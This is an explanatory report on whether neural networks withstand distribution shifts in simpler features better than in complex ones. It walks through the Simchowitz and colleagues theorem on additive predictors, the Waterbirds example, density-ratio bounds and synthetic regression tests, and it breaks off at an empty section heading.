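# Does deep learning generalise more robustly under shifts in simple features than in complex ones?

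## What is being claimed, and what would count as a test

A machine learning model learns from examples, and people then use it on cases that may not resemble them. Under this mismatch, called distribution shift, the data the model is used on contain things in different proportions or combinations from its training data. Performance usually drops, though some changes do far more damage than others. Researchers want to predict which changes a given model will handle well, since collecting data for every possible change is expensive and some changes only appear after deployment.

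Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) propose in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* that a model performs better when the simpler of two features shifts than when the more complex one does. They also propose that ordinary measurements made without any shift show which feature is simpler. A feature here is a property of the input whose distribution can change, such as the weight of a load or the background of a photograph. Their example is a four-legged robot that has learned by trial and error to carry loads over several kinds of ground. It may later meet loads of a new shape or size, or unfamiliar terrain. If it relies on a camera, the light may change, and if it relies on touch sensors, rain may fall on them. They ask which of these changes would hurt performance most, and whether the training data can be used to predict this.

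At present the usual way to find out is to run a large number of trials. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot models that act on camera images and written instructions. They ran 93,800 simulated trials, most of them with one of 22 disturbances at one of three strengths. On average, the models kept 33% of their undisturbed success rate when part of the camera's view was blocked, and 78% when an irrelevant object was added to the scene. A rule that gave even a rough ranking of the disturbances in advance would save much of this work.

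### The basic terms, on one small table

Waterbirds is a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the same images, lists how many of each combination the training set holds:

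| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The two features are bird type and background. Bird type is also the label, which the model must output. The training images are drawn from the training distribution, in which 77% of images show landbirds, 74% have land backgrounds, and 95% of each bird type appear on the matching background. The images the model is later given are drawn from the test distribution. If the two distributions are the same, these new images are in-distribution.

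The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) on the training data and takes no special measure against shift. The generalisation gap is performance on the training data minus performance on fresh in-distribution data. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a network that classified every training image correctly and 97.3% of fresh ones, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. On the worst of the four combinations in the table, the same network scored 60.0%, a gap of 40 points. The average barely reflects this because the rare combinations contribute little to it.

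Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and expected target stays fixed. An albatross in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird, so changing how often each pairing of bird and background in the table occurs is a covariate shift, provided the whole picture determines the label. If ornithologists reclassified grebes as landbirds, the relation would change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for dividing a drop in performance between these two causes. The 2023 proposal examined in this report concerns only changes in the inputs.

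Within covariate shift, it is also important to distinguish marginal shifts from correlation shifts. A marginal shift changes how often the values of one feature occur, and so changes the row or column totals in the table. A correlation shift changes how often values of different features occur together, but leaves those totals the same. For example, if bird type and background were unrelated, but each type and background stayed as common as before, the top row would be 2,729 and 953, and the bottom row 825 and 288. The totals would be unchanged, but waterbirds on land would be about fifteen times as common. Monitoring each feature's frequencies separately would miss this shift, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates.

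That factor of fifteen is a density ratio: how many times likelier an event is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the smallest number ν for which

P_test(A) ≤ ν · P_train(A)

holds for every event A. For a small table, ν is simply the largest ratio in any cell. They calculate one such number for the two features jointly and another for the more complex feature alone. If the test distribution contains something that training could never produce, such as a wholly new terrain, ν is infinite, and they need gentler measures for that case.

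The test set that comes with Waterbirds combines both kinds of change. It splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, which removes the correlation and raises the share of images with water backgrounds from 26% to 50%. Landbirds on water become ten times as common, but the overall share of landbirds only rises from 77% to 78%. This is called heterogeneous shift because the distribution of one feature (background) changes much more than that of the other (bird type).

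### Sensitive to what, exactly?

Sensitivity is how much performance changes when a feature's distribution shifts by a stated amount, and resilience is low sensitivity. The phrase "sensitive to background" is ambiguous, as two imaginary classifiers for the table above show. One uses only the background. The other uses the bird, but glare off the water causes errors, so it is right on 95% of land images and 80% of water images, whichever bird they show. Their accuracies are as follows.

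| | Training proportions | Water backgrounds raised to 50% | Link between bird and background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by background alone | 95.0% | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| Goes by the bird, errs more on water | 91.1% | 87.5% | 91.1% |

In the middle column each background keeps its own mix of birds; in the last column all totals stay the same. The two classifiers lose 3.2 and 3.6 points in the middle column, so by that measure they would seem about equally sensitive to background. In the last column, the first classifier loses 32 points and the second loses none. Part of the 32-point loss may come from the size of the shift, since no event becomes more than twice as likely in the middle column, while one becomes fifteen times as likely in the last. But size cannot explain the second row, where the smaller shift does harm and the larger one does not.

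Trained networks show a similar split. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat an attribute's frequency and its link to the label as factors that can be varied separately. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, applied this scheme in more than 100,000 experiments. With training sets of equal size, a broken correlation with the label harmed performance most, followed by attribute values absent from training, then uneven frequencies. The comparison rests mainly on two datasets, one of drawn shapes and one of celebrity faces. Counterexamples to the correlation made up only 1% of the training data, so the order may partly reflect how extreme that condition was.

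*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a large body of work that attributes failures under shift to networks relying on simple but unreliable features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues in which networks that saw a handwritten digit joined to a photograph of a car or truck used only the digit. Given this work, a claim that networks are more resilient to shifts in simple features than in complex ones sounds backwards.

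### What "simpler" means

Simchowitz and colleagues define the simpler of two features as the one with the smaller generalisation error on a prediction task that involves it, when training and test data come from the same distribution. These auxiliary tasks serve only to measure how hard each feature is to learn. For Waterbirds, the experimenter trains one network to predict the background and another to predict the bird type, then compares their errors on new images from the training distribution.

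Simplicity here is a relation between two features, for a given kind of network and amount of data, so a feature may be simple compared with one alternative and complex compared with another. Simplicity in this sense does not depend directly on how plain a feature looks or how briefly a person could describe it.

The definition has some slack in it. "Generalisation error" can mean the error on fresh data, or the difference between that error and the training error. For their regression experiment the paper's appendix uses the difference, which is the generalisation gap. The two readings agree when both networks fit their training data equally well, but they need not agree otherwise. In the paper's own figures for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, a network detects brown hair with 88.6% accuracy in training and 88.5% on the test set. For a slightly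 open mouth the figures are 95.7% and 93.6%. By the gap, brown hair is simpler; by the error on fresh images, the open mouth is. (Some of these numbers have standard errors of nearly a point, so nobody should lean hard on a ranking by gap.)

The choice of auxiliary task also requires judgment. Naming the background is an obvious counterpart to naming the bird. For a robot arm whose load varies in mass and whose joints vary in damping, the authors had a network predict the next state of the arm and object while one of the two properties varied. That seems reasonable, but another experimenter might have chosen a different task.

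### Three claims that are easy to run together

The paper contains a theorem, an empirical generalisation and a practical recipe. Evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The theorem is about additive predictors, which add a function of one feature to a function of the other. It shows that, under certain conditions, ERM gives a bound on test error that is less sensitive to shifts in the simple feature than to shifts in the complex one. "Simple" has a different meaning here. It means that training picks that part of the predictor from a family of functions that is small in a precise mathematical sense. A bound guarantees only that the error stays below a certain level, so the larger of two errors can have the lower bound. Ordinary deep networks don't have to be additive, so the theorem motivates a hypothesis about them but doesn't prove it.

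The empirical claim is that deep learning models in general lose less performance when the simpler feature shifts. The paper states this more strongly in its introduction, which says the pattern appeared consistently across the tasks, than in its discussion, which says its notion of simplicity was predictive "in most of our experiments". One clear counterexample would refute a universal law, but testing for a tendency requires many pairs of features, chosen without regard to the outcome.

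The practical claim is that the auxiliary tasks reveal the ranking in advance. The owner of the walking robot would care about this claim because the tasks require labels for the features but no data from the new environment. It could be false even if the empirical claim were true, because generalisation on an auxiliary task might be a poor measure of complexity. Simchowitz and colleagues say they believe such generalisation is the correct empirical counterpart to the theorem's measure, but they do not derive it. Testing the two claims separately requires a way to judge simplicity without the auxiliary tasks. Synthetic tasks provide one, since the experimenter can make one feature's function more complicated than the other's. There is no such way with photographs, so experiments on them more or less test both claims at once.

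### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares two features and shifts them one at a time, which is hard because features are often linked. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that changing a single factor in a robot task, such as an object or its position, can change several demands on the model at once. The same problem arises in the Waterbirds dataset, where the two-by-two table of bird type and background has only three free proportions: how common waterbirds are, how common water backgrounds are, and how strongly the two go together. If waterbirds stay at 23% of images and water backgrounds rise to 50%, at least 27% of images must show a landbird on water, compared with 4% in training. Changing the frequency of water backgrounds has then also changed their correlation with bird type. Experimenters should therefore report the proportion of images in all four cells.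 They should also state whether one of the features is the label, as bird type is in Waterbirds, because shifting the label's frequency changes which answers the model has to give as well as the conditions in which it gives them.

The experimenter has to choose a measure of simplicity before applying the shift. If they decide afterwards which feature was simple, they can make almost any result look as if the shift in the simple feature did less harm.

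The shifts must also be of comparable size, and there is no neutral way to measure size. One of the robot models that Chen and colleagues tested, π0.5, kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur and 0.5% under strong blur. Under distracting instructions it kept between 60% and 73% at every strength. The two disturbances are therefore about equally harmful at the mild setting, but blur is far worse at the strong one. General-purpose distances between datasets do not solve this problem. *OoD-Bench* (2021) found that two common ones barely register correlation shift on coloured versions of handwritten digits. Density ratios do register it, but two shifts with the same ratio can still differ in how difficult they are for a model. The best an experimenter can do is probably to vary each feature over a range, state the range in some common unit, and check whether the same shift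 is more harmful throughout.

Finally, both shifts need the same performance measure, chosen beforehand. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that many shifts don't affect a particular model or metric, and that some raise performance. For the bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination were 37 points apart, so a test that scored one shift by the average and the other by the worst case could make either shift look more harmful.

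## What learning theory proves about additive predictors

House prices make a convenient example of the additive predictors that the theorem covers. Let x be a house's floor area and y its position on the map. Area might add a fixed amount per square metre, while the effect of location varies from street to street in ways that no short formula captures. Simchowitz and colleagues study targets z of the form

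z = f₀(x) + g₀(y) + noise

where x is the simple feature and y the complex one.

The learning algorithm doesn't know f₀ and g₀. It searches two families of candidate functions, F for x and G for y. For the houses, F might hold all straight lines and G all functions that change smoothly across the map. ERM picks the pair (f, g) with the smallest average squared error on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) + g(yᵢ) − zᵢ)²

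The excess risk is the average squared distance between f(x) + g(y) and f₀(x) + g₀(y). It leaves out the noise, which no predictor could remove. R_train and R_test are the excess risks under the training and test distributions.

The theorem needs four assumptions.

- Only the inputs shift. A house of given area and position has the same expected price in both distributions: E_train[z | x, y] = E_test[z | x, y].
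- The families contain the truth (the model is "well specified"): f₀ ∈ F and g₀ ∈ G. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ², though the argument extends to other noise with similarly thin tails.
- Some number B limits every candidate: |f(x)| ≤ B and |g(y)| ≤ B.
- G is rich enough to absorb certain mistakes in f. This is called conditional completeness, and it is the only unusual item on the list.

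To see what the last assumption means, suppose the true value of a square metre is £2,000 but f learns £2,100. Then f overvalues a house of 100 m² by £10,000 and one of 60 m² by £6,000. If houses average 100 m² in one neighbourhood and 60 m² in another, g can cancel most of this error by subtracting £10,000 in the first neighbourhood and £6,000 in the second. The remaining error is £100 for each square metre by which a house differs from its neighbourhood's average. If houses within each neighbourhood are similar in size, the mistake in f barely shows in the training data.

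Training can therefore recover f₀ only up to a bias that depends on y:

β(y) = E_train[f(x) − f₀(x) | y]

In the extreme case where every house in a neighbourhood has the same area, x is a function of y, and we cannot separate their contributions using the data.

Conditional completeness requires that whenever f and g already fit well, meaning R_train(f, g) ≤ γ² for some fixed γ > 0, the function g − β also belongs to G. An appendix to the paper works this out for the partially linear model, a standard tool in econometrics. With a single number x, it reads

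z = θ₀x + h₁(y) + ε,  x = h₀(y) + τ

where ε averages zero for any given x and y, and τ averages zero for any given y. If training settles on the slope θ, the bias is (θ − θ₀)·h₀(y). So G has to represent the map of average house sizes, h₀, as well as the map of location premiums, h₁. A family that could tell towns apart but not streets would fail if house sizes varied by street. The condition is much easier to meet when x and y are independent, because β is then a constant and G only has to allow for adding constants. It also holds for linear families when x and y are jointly Gaussian.

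### Splitting the error in two

The bias also gives a useful way to divide the prediction error. Define

a = f(x) − f₀(x) − β(y),  b = g(y) − g₀(y) + β(y)

a and b add up to the whole error because β cancels. For the houses, a is the remaining error of £100 for each square metre by which a house differs from the local average, and b is whatever g still gets wrong after allowing for the mistake in f. The error in f, E_f, is the average of a² in training, and the error in g, E_g, is the average of b².

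In training, R_train = E_f + E_g exactly. At any fixed y, b is a constant and a averages zero by the definition of β, so their product averages zero too. A shift can break this balance, for example by putting unusually large houses in one neighbourhood. For the test distribution, Simchowitz and colleagues therefore use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The last step is that a shift can raise the average of a squared quantity at most by the density ratio of the variables it depends on. Here a² depends on both features and b² on y alone, so

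R_test ≤ 2(ν_xy · E_f + ν_y · E_g)

where ν_xy is the density ratio for the two features jointly and ν_y the ratio for y. The standard bound applies the joint ratio to everything:

R_test ≤ ν_xy · (E_f + E_g)

Suppose the error in f is 0.001, the error in g is 0.02, and x and y are independent in training. Independence makes β a constant, so a depends on x alone, and the density ratio for x can take the place of ν_xy in the new bound. Shifting one feature 50-fold and leaving the other alone gives these guarantees:

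| | New bound | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|
| x shifts 50-fold | 2(50 × 0.001 + 0.02) = 0.14 | 50 × 0.021 = 1.05 |
| y shifts 50-fold | 2(0.001 + 50 × 0.02) = 2.00 | 50 × 0.021 = 1.05 |

For the shift in y, the factor of 2 makes the new bound worse than the old one. Both bounds are valid, so the best guarantees are 0.14 for the simple feature and 1.05 for the complex one. With these two errors, the new bound is better only when the joint ratio is more than about 2.1 times the ratio for y. If the error in f were as large as the error in g, the new bound would never be better.

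The new bound covers correlation shifts as well as marginal shifts in x. However much the link between the features changes, ν_y stays at 1 as long as the frequencies of each feature stay the same. Removing the link between bird and background in the Waterbirds table made one combination about fifteen times as common. With a joint ratio of 15 and the same two errors as before, the new bound is 2(15 × 0.001 + 0.02) = 0.07 and the standard bound is 0.315.

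Density ratios can make a shift look very large, because they depend only on the event whose probability grows by the largest factor. If x is Gaussian and its standard deviation triples, the maximum ratio is infinite, because the ratio grows without limit towards the tails. When F contains only linear functions, the bound can instead use the factor by which the variance of x around its expected value given y grows. Tripling the standard deviation multiplies the variance by nine, so the bound becomes 2(9 × 0.001 + 0.02) = 0.058.

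For general families, Simchowitz and colleagues set aside the test cases whose density ratio exceeds some threshold and assume the largest possible error on those. In one of their examples, y takes n equally likely values in training and n + 1 in testing, and the new value adds 64B²/(n + 1) to the bound. For a robot trained on a hundred terrains and tested on those plus one more, this term is about 0.63 if B = 1. The bound remains finite, but the added term is about thirty times the whole training risk of 0.021 in the example above.

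### How fast each part is learned

The new bound is only useful if the error in f is much smaller than the error in g. This might not hold even when f is simple, because ERM fits both functions at once and errors in g could increase the error in f. The size of this effect depends on the sizes of the two function families, which the theorem measures by metric entropy.

The metric entropy of a family of functions at a tolerance ε is the natural logarithm of the length of the shortest list of functions that has one within ε of every member of the family. For straight lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, on inputs from 0 to 1, a list of 100 lines is enough at ε = 0.01, so the entropy is 4.6. A larger family contains every curve from the origin that is never steeper than those lines. Such a curve can go up or down in each of about 100 small steps, so the list needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰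 curves, and the entropy is about 69. As ε shrinks, the entropy of the lines grows like log(1/ε) and that of the curves like 1/ε.

More generally, the entropy of a family with d free parameters grows like d·log(1/ε). The entropy of a richer family grows like ε^(−p), where p increases with richness. If a family's only restriction is a limit on steepness, p equals the number of input variables.

Metric entropy determines how fast ERM learns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error after n examples is of order

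- r = d/n for a family with d parameters,
- r = n^(−2/(2+p)) for an exponent p up to 2,
- r = n^(−1/p) for an exponent p above 2.

The theorem also uses a cruder quantity, s, which is n^(−1/2) for p up to 2 and n^(−1/p) above that. For s, the tolerance has to hold at every data point, whereas for r it has to hold only on average. Theorem 2 in the paper states that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

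E_f ≤ r(F) + s(G)² + σ²/n

Theorem 1 puts this into the split bound:

R_test ≤ ν_xy · (r(F) + s(G)² + σ²/n) + ν_y · r(G)

In the standard analysis, the joint ratio multiplies r(G) as well. In Theorem 1 it multiplies only s(G)², which is usually far smaller.

Take a case where f has a few parameters, G has exponent 1, and n = 1,000,000. Then r(F) is about 10⁻⁶. For G, r is n^(−2/3) = 10⁻⁴, while s is n^(−1/2) = 10⁻³, so s² is 10⁻⁶. With a noise variance near 1, σ²/n is also 10⁻⁶. The error in f is therefore of order 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times smaller than the error in g, although ERM learned both from the same examples. If the joint distribution then shifts 50-fold while y keeps its own distribution, the new bound is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the standard one about 5 × 10⁻³. (Since this ignores constants, only the orders of magnitude mean anything.)

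The advantage depends on how complex G is, and it does not simply grow with complexity. With the same million examples, the formulas give:

| Exponent p of G | Error in g, r(G) | What G adds to the error in f, s(G)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 4 |

The ratio peaks at p = 2. For larger p, g becomes so hard to learn that its rate approaches 1, and squaring a number close to 1 changes it little. If y were an image with a thousand pixels and G were restricted only by a limit on steepness, r(G) would be 0.99 and s(G)² would be 0.97. Theorem 1 would then barely improve on the standard bound. It is informative about images only if the functions to be learned have much more structure than a limit on steepness provides.

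### Where the square comes from

The proof starts from the fact that the fitted pair (f, g) does at least as well on the training sample as any other pair in the two families. One such pair is the true f₀ together with g + β. This is where conditional completeness comes in, since g + β has to belong to G. (The paper states the condition with g − β, but the comparison needs a plus sign. It makes no difference in the partially linear model if G contains all multiples of h₀ added to h₁.) Writing out the squared errors of both pairs and cancelling common terms leaves

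average of a² ≤ 2 · (average of a × noise) − 2 · (average of a × b)

with all averages taken over the training sample. The first term on the right depends on how well functions like a can mimic random noise. That is a matter of F's complexity alone, because β is no more complex than the functions in F that give rise to it.

G affects the error in f through the second term. The product a × b averages zero over the training distribution, but only approximately zero over a finite sample. A large family G contains many candidates for b, and some will correlate with a in the sample by chance. If a has typical size t, this chance correlation contributes at most about t · D, where D is G's Dudley integral, the square root of the metric entropy integrated over all tolerances and divided by √n. Leaving out the part that depends on F, the inequality becomes t² ≤ t · D, so t ≤ D. The error in f is of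 order t² and D is of order s(G), so G contributes at most order s(G)² to the error.

In the example with exponent 1, D is about 0.001. If a had a typical size of 0.1, the left side of the inequality would be 0.01, but chance alignment could contribute only about 0.0001, so ERM would have chosen a different f. The two sides are roughly equal only when a is about 0.001.

Simchowitz and colleagues call the size at which this balance occurs the cross-critical radius. To bound it, they prove a new inequality for products of functions from two families, similar in form to Hölder's inequality. Their bound multiplies each family's Dudley integral by the size of the functions in the other family, which produces the factor t in t · D. That size is typically much smaller than the other family's own Dudley integral, which a more obvious bound would use in its place.

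### Finite families

Theorem 1 gives no improvement when G is finite or has a fixed number of parameters. In that case r(G) already shrinks like 1/n, and so does s(G)². Theorem 3 covers these families under an extra condition called hypercontractivity, which rules out errors that are tiny almost everywhere and large in a few rare places. If the logarithms of the number of functions in F and G are at most d₁ and d₂, then up to constants

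R_test ≤ (1/n) · (ν_xy · d₁ + ν_y · d₂ + ν_xy · d₂ · φ)

where φ is the fraction of G's complexity that the joint ratio still multiplies. In one version of the condition, which limits the fourth moments of the errors, φ = (d₂/n)^(1/2) + (d₁/d₂)^(1/4).

With d₁ = 10, d₂ = 10,000 and a million examples, φ is 0.28. If the joint ratio is 50 and y does not shift, the bound is 0.15, compared with 0.50 from the standard analysis. This gain is smaller than in the example with exponent 1. More data barely improve φ, which is still 0.19 with a hundred million examples, because the second term depends only on the relative size of the families. Under the stronger condition that the errors have tails as thin as a Gaussian's, φ is (d₂/n)(d₁ + log n), which falls to zero as n grows.

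### A similar result from economics

The squared rate has a precedent in orthogonal machine learning, also known as double or debiased machine learning. Economists often want to estimate the effect of one variable, such as a training course, while adjusting for many others whose effects don't interest them. Orthogonal machine learning first learns the nuisance function g, using separate data or another extra source of information, and then uses it to estimate f. Errors in g then affect the estimate of f only through their square.

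According to Simchowitz and colleagues, plain ERM gets nearly the same benefit without the first stage. Its task is easier because it only involves predicting the sum f₀ + g₀. An economist wants f₀ itself, which requires resolving the ambiguity that β describes. The two-stage method has a better guarantee, though. Its bound uses the density ratio for x alone instead of Theorem 1's joint ratio, and r(G)² instead of s(G)². In the example with exponent 1, r(G)² is 10⁻⁸ and s(G)² is 10⁻⁶, but the noise term σ²/n is 10⁻⁶ in either case, so using r(G)² changes the bound only by a constant factor. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap comes from their analysis or from ERM itself.

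### When only the combinations change

An additive predictor can sometimes predict correctly for combinations of features it has never seen, and the reason has nothing to do with which feature is simpler. Suppose x and y are binary features, and in the training data the target is 10 when both are 0, 12 when only x is 1, and 15 when only y is 1. If the target is additive, x adds 2 and y adds 5, so the target must be 17 when both are 1, even if that combination never occurred in training.

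Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study predictors that sum arbitrary functions of separate features. They mainly consider shifts in which each feature's own distribution stays roughly the same but the joint distribution may change a great deal. They prove that such predictors can extrapolate to the new distribution if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly a combination of the others. The result allows the density ratio between the new and original distributions to be infinite, though they describe their assumptions as "stylized".

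If the three combinations above are equally common in training, the two binary features have a correlation of −0.5. If each feature keeps its frequencies at test time but the two become independent, the unseen combination makes up a ninth of cases. The density ratio is then infinite, but the excess risk of an additive predictor can at most double. In general, elementary algebra shows that removing a correlation ρ between two binary features in this way multiplies the excess risk by at most 1/(1 − |ρ|). For the correlation in the Waterbirds table, 0.87, the factor is about 7.5, half the density ratio. The factor grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. At a correlation of 1, training shows only cases where both features are 0 or both are 1, so the data determine the sum of the two effects but not the size of each.

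Additive structure therefore gives some protection against correlation shifts, whichever feature is simpler. Simchowitz and colleagues allow each feature's own distribution to change too, and it can be of any kind, but they measure shifts more crudely.

Neither result allows for interactions. If the target in the example were 30 when both features are 1, we could not tell from the three observed values. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) makes some progress by adding nonlinear functions of weighted sums of the inputs, with the noise entering before the nonlinearity. The noise pushes each function's argument beyond the values that the inputs alone would produce, so the training data contain some information about how the function behaves there. This relies on the assumption that the noise enters in this way.

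### Newer results on ERM under covariate shift

Other work supports plain ERM when the model has a fixed number of parameters. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 result on maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising squared error when the noise is Gaussian. If the model is well specified and the training distribution has a single best parameter, maximum likelihood achieves the best possible worst-case rate without any data from the test distribution.

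Their own paper deals with the case where several parameters fit the training distribution equally well and differ only outside it. They assume the true parameter is the simplest by some fixed measure, such as the size of the weights. ERM with a penalty on that measure then finds it, with an error of order 1/n if the true parameter is simpler than every alternative by a fixed margin.

To motivate the assumption, Ge and colleagues trained a small network to copy its three inputs near four corners of a cube, and it also copied them correctly near the other four. Networks that they trained to give wrong answers at the other four corners consistently had larger weights. "Simple" describes the whole predictor here, so the result does not rank individual features. It also assumes that no shortcut is simpler than the true rule.

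When inputs from the test distribution are available, the usual alternative to plain ERM is to give more weight to training examples that resemble them. This requires an estimate of the density ratio, and *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that the method performs poorly unless that estimate is very accurate. The paper analyses a correction that is less sensitive to errors in the estimate and proves a rate of 1/n for models with a fixed number of parameters. ERM may be hard to beat in practice partly because the ratio is difficult to estimate. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest another reason, that ERM already adapts to shifts in simple features.

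### What the theorem leaves open

Theorems 1 to 3 compare upper bounds, so the actual errors can be in the opposite order. In the earlier example with independent features, the errors were 0.001 in f and 0.02 in g. Suppose the error in f is concentrated in 2% of the values of x, while the error in g has the same size everywhere, with random signs. A 50-fold shift that moves all of the simple feature x into that 2% then raises the risk from 0.021 to 0.07, while a 50-fold shift in the complex feature y leaves it at 0.021. Both results are consistent with the bounds.

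Proving that shifts in the complex feature are worse would also require lower bounds, which show how large the error must be in some cases whatever the method. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves both upper and lower bounds for smooth functions, but doesn't divide the input into a simple and a complex part. Even if it did, the worst case over all smooth functions may not be typical of the functions people want to learn.

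The theorem also assumes that ERM finds an exact minimiser of the training loss. Deep networks are trained by gradient descent, which may stop before reaching a minimum and favours some functions over others when many fit the data equally well. Theorists have studied training algorithms under covariate shift in models much simpler than deep networks. For linear regression, *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent comes close to the best achievable risk for a wide range of shifts.

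The theorem's most serious limitation is probably that it requires x and y to be given separately, each with its own family of functions. The regression experiment in the 2023 paper satisfies this by construction. With a photograph, however, a network has to extract the bird and the background from the same pixels with the same weights, so there are no separate families F and G whose entropies could be compared.

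In the Waterbirds images, the background has no effect on the correct label, so f₀ is zero. About 5% of each bird type appears on the unusual background. Suppose an additive model received bird and background as separate inputs, with landbirds coded as 0 and waterbirds as 1. If bird and background are independent within each bird type, an error of 0.001 in f means that changing the background moves the prediction by only about 0.15, which is too little to turn a confident "landbird" into "waterbird". By contrast, the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the images themselves was wrong on 40% of images in its worst combination of bird type and background.

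## Controlled tests on synthetic tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues first ran a synthetic regression in the additive form that their theorem assumes. It is the closest of their tests to the theory and the easiest to check for fairness.

### A regression with two random functions

The target is z = f₀(x) + g₀(y), where f₀ and g₀ are neural networks with random weights and one hidden layer. The simple feature x is a list of three numbers, and f₀ has 32 hidden units. The experimenters made g₀(y) more complex in two separate ways. In the six-input version, y has six numbers and g₀ has 32 hidden units. In the wide version, y has three numbers and g₀ has 4,096 hidden units.

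To confirm that x was simpler, they trained one network to predict f₀(x) and another to predict g₀(y), with no shift, and compared the generalisation gaps in mean squared error.

| Function | Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 3 | 32 | 161 | 0.000025 |
| g₀, six-input version | 6 | 32 | 257 | 0.000049 |
| g₀, wide version | 3 | 4,096 | 20,481 | 0.000078 |

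By this measure, x is simpler in both versions, though only by a factor of two or three. The wide network has 127 times as many parameters as the one for x (calculated from the layer sizes), but its gap is only about three times as large.

Each value of x comes from one of two overlapping clusters, a common one centred where every coordinate is −1 and a rare one centred where every coordinate is 1. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Values of y come from two clusters of the same kind. In training, each feature has a 1% chance of coming from its rare cluster, independently of the other. Of the 100,000 training examples, about 1,000 have a rare x, about 1,000 have a rare y, and about ten have both. At test time, Simchowitz and colleagues raised the chance of a rare value to 10%, 20%, 50%, 90% and 99% for one feature, while the other kept its training distribution.

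The experiment tested two predictors. The additive one has a separate network for each feature and sums their outputs. The joint one is a single network that receives x and y as one list and can combine them in any way. On average over four replicates, the error of both predictors rose less when x shifted than when y did.

The result for the joint network is more interesting because the theorem doesn't cover it. For the additive predictor, a simple explanation is nearly enough. When the features are independent, a shift in x mostly exposes the error in f and a shift in y the error in g, so the error grows more when the shift is in the feature whose function the network learned less well. For networks of this size, the theorem's guarantee would hardly differ from the standard one. With the parameter counts above, and ignoring constants, the joint density ratio in one version of Theorem 3 still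 multiplies about 75% of g's complexity in the wide version and 94% in the six-input version.

The experiment also tests the auxiliary tasks. Without a shift, 99% of the values come from the common cluster, so the generalisation gaps mainly reflect errors there. After the largest shift, 99% of the shifted feature's values come from the rare cluster. The ranking from the common cluster also held in the rare one, where the networks had seen far fewer examples.

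### Whether the two shifts are equally large

Let A be the density of the rare cluster at some point and B that of the common cluster. If a shift raises the probability of the rare cluster from 0.01 to p, the density ratio at that point is

(p·A + (1 − p)·B) / (0.01·A + 0.99·B)

This is a weighted average of p/0.01 and (1 − p)/0.99, so it is at most the larger of the two. For p = 0.99 they are 99 and about 0.01, so the ratio is at most 99, and it approaches 99 at points far out on the rare side, where B is negligible compared with A. The five test settings have maximum ratios of 10, 20, 50, 90 and 99. The same values hold for y, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. They also hold for the two features jointly, because the features are independent and only one of them shifts.

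The shifts in x and y are exactly equal by the theorem's measure. In the wide version they also match in every other respect, because x and y have the same distribution. In the six-input version they share only the maximum. The cluster centres are 3.5 apart for x and 4.9 apart for y, so y's clusters overlap less. At the centre of the rare cluster, the ratio is about 80 for x and almost 99 for y.

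More importantly, the smaller overlap leaves less training data near the rare centre of y. About 5,100 of the 100,000 training values of x lie nearer to the rare centre than to the common one, most of them strays from the common cluster, compared with only about 1,700 for y. The network therefore had about three times as much data on the side to which x moved as on the side to which y moved, which could by itself make the shift in y more harmful. The wide version doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

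### What the regression leaves out

The two features are independent in training, which removes the main difficulty that the theorem was meant to handle. If rare values of x occurred only with rare values of y, shifting either feature alone would produce combinations absent from training, and the network's errors would depend on how training happened to divide the joint effect between them. It isn't obvious that the network would still generalise more robustly under shifts in the simpler feature.

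The models are also almost exactly right for the task. Each part of the additive predictor has the same architecture as the function it has to learn. The joint network is slightly too small, because it has only as many hidden units as g₀. In the six-input version it has 32 units for a target that generally needs 64, yet the result was the same. But no version has a target in which the effect of x depends on y, where an additive predictor would be badly wrong.

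There is no control run in which f₀ and g₀ are equally complex, which would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Two pairs of function sizes with four replicates each are also a small sample from which to infer a general tendency of deep learning.

The experiment also has the theorem's most serious limitation, since even the joint network receives x and y as separate numbers and doesn't have to extract them from raw inputs such as pixels.

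### Images with known shapes and colours

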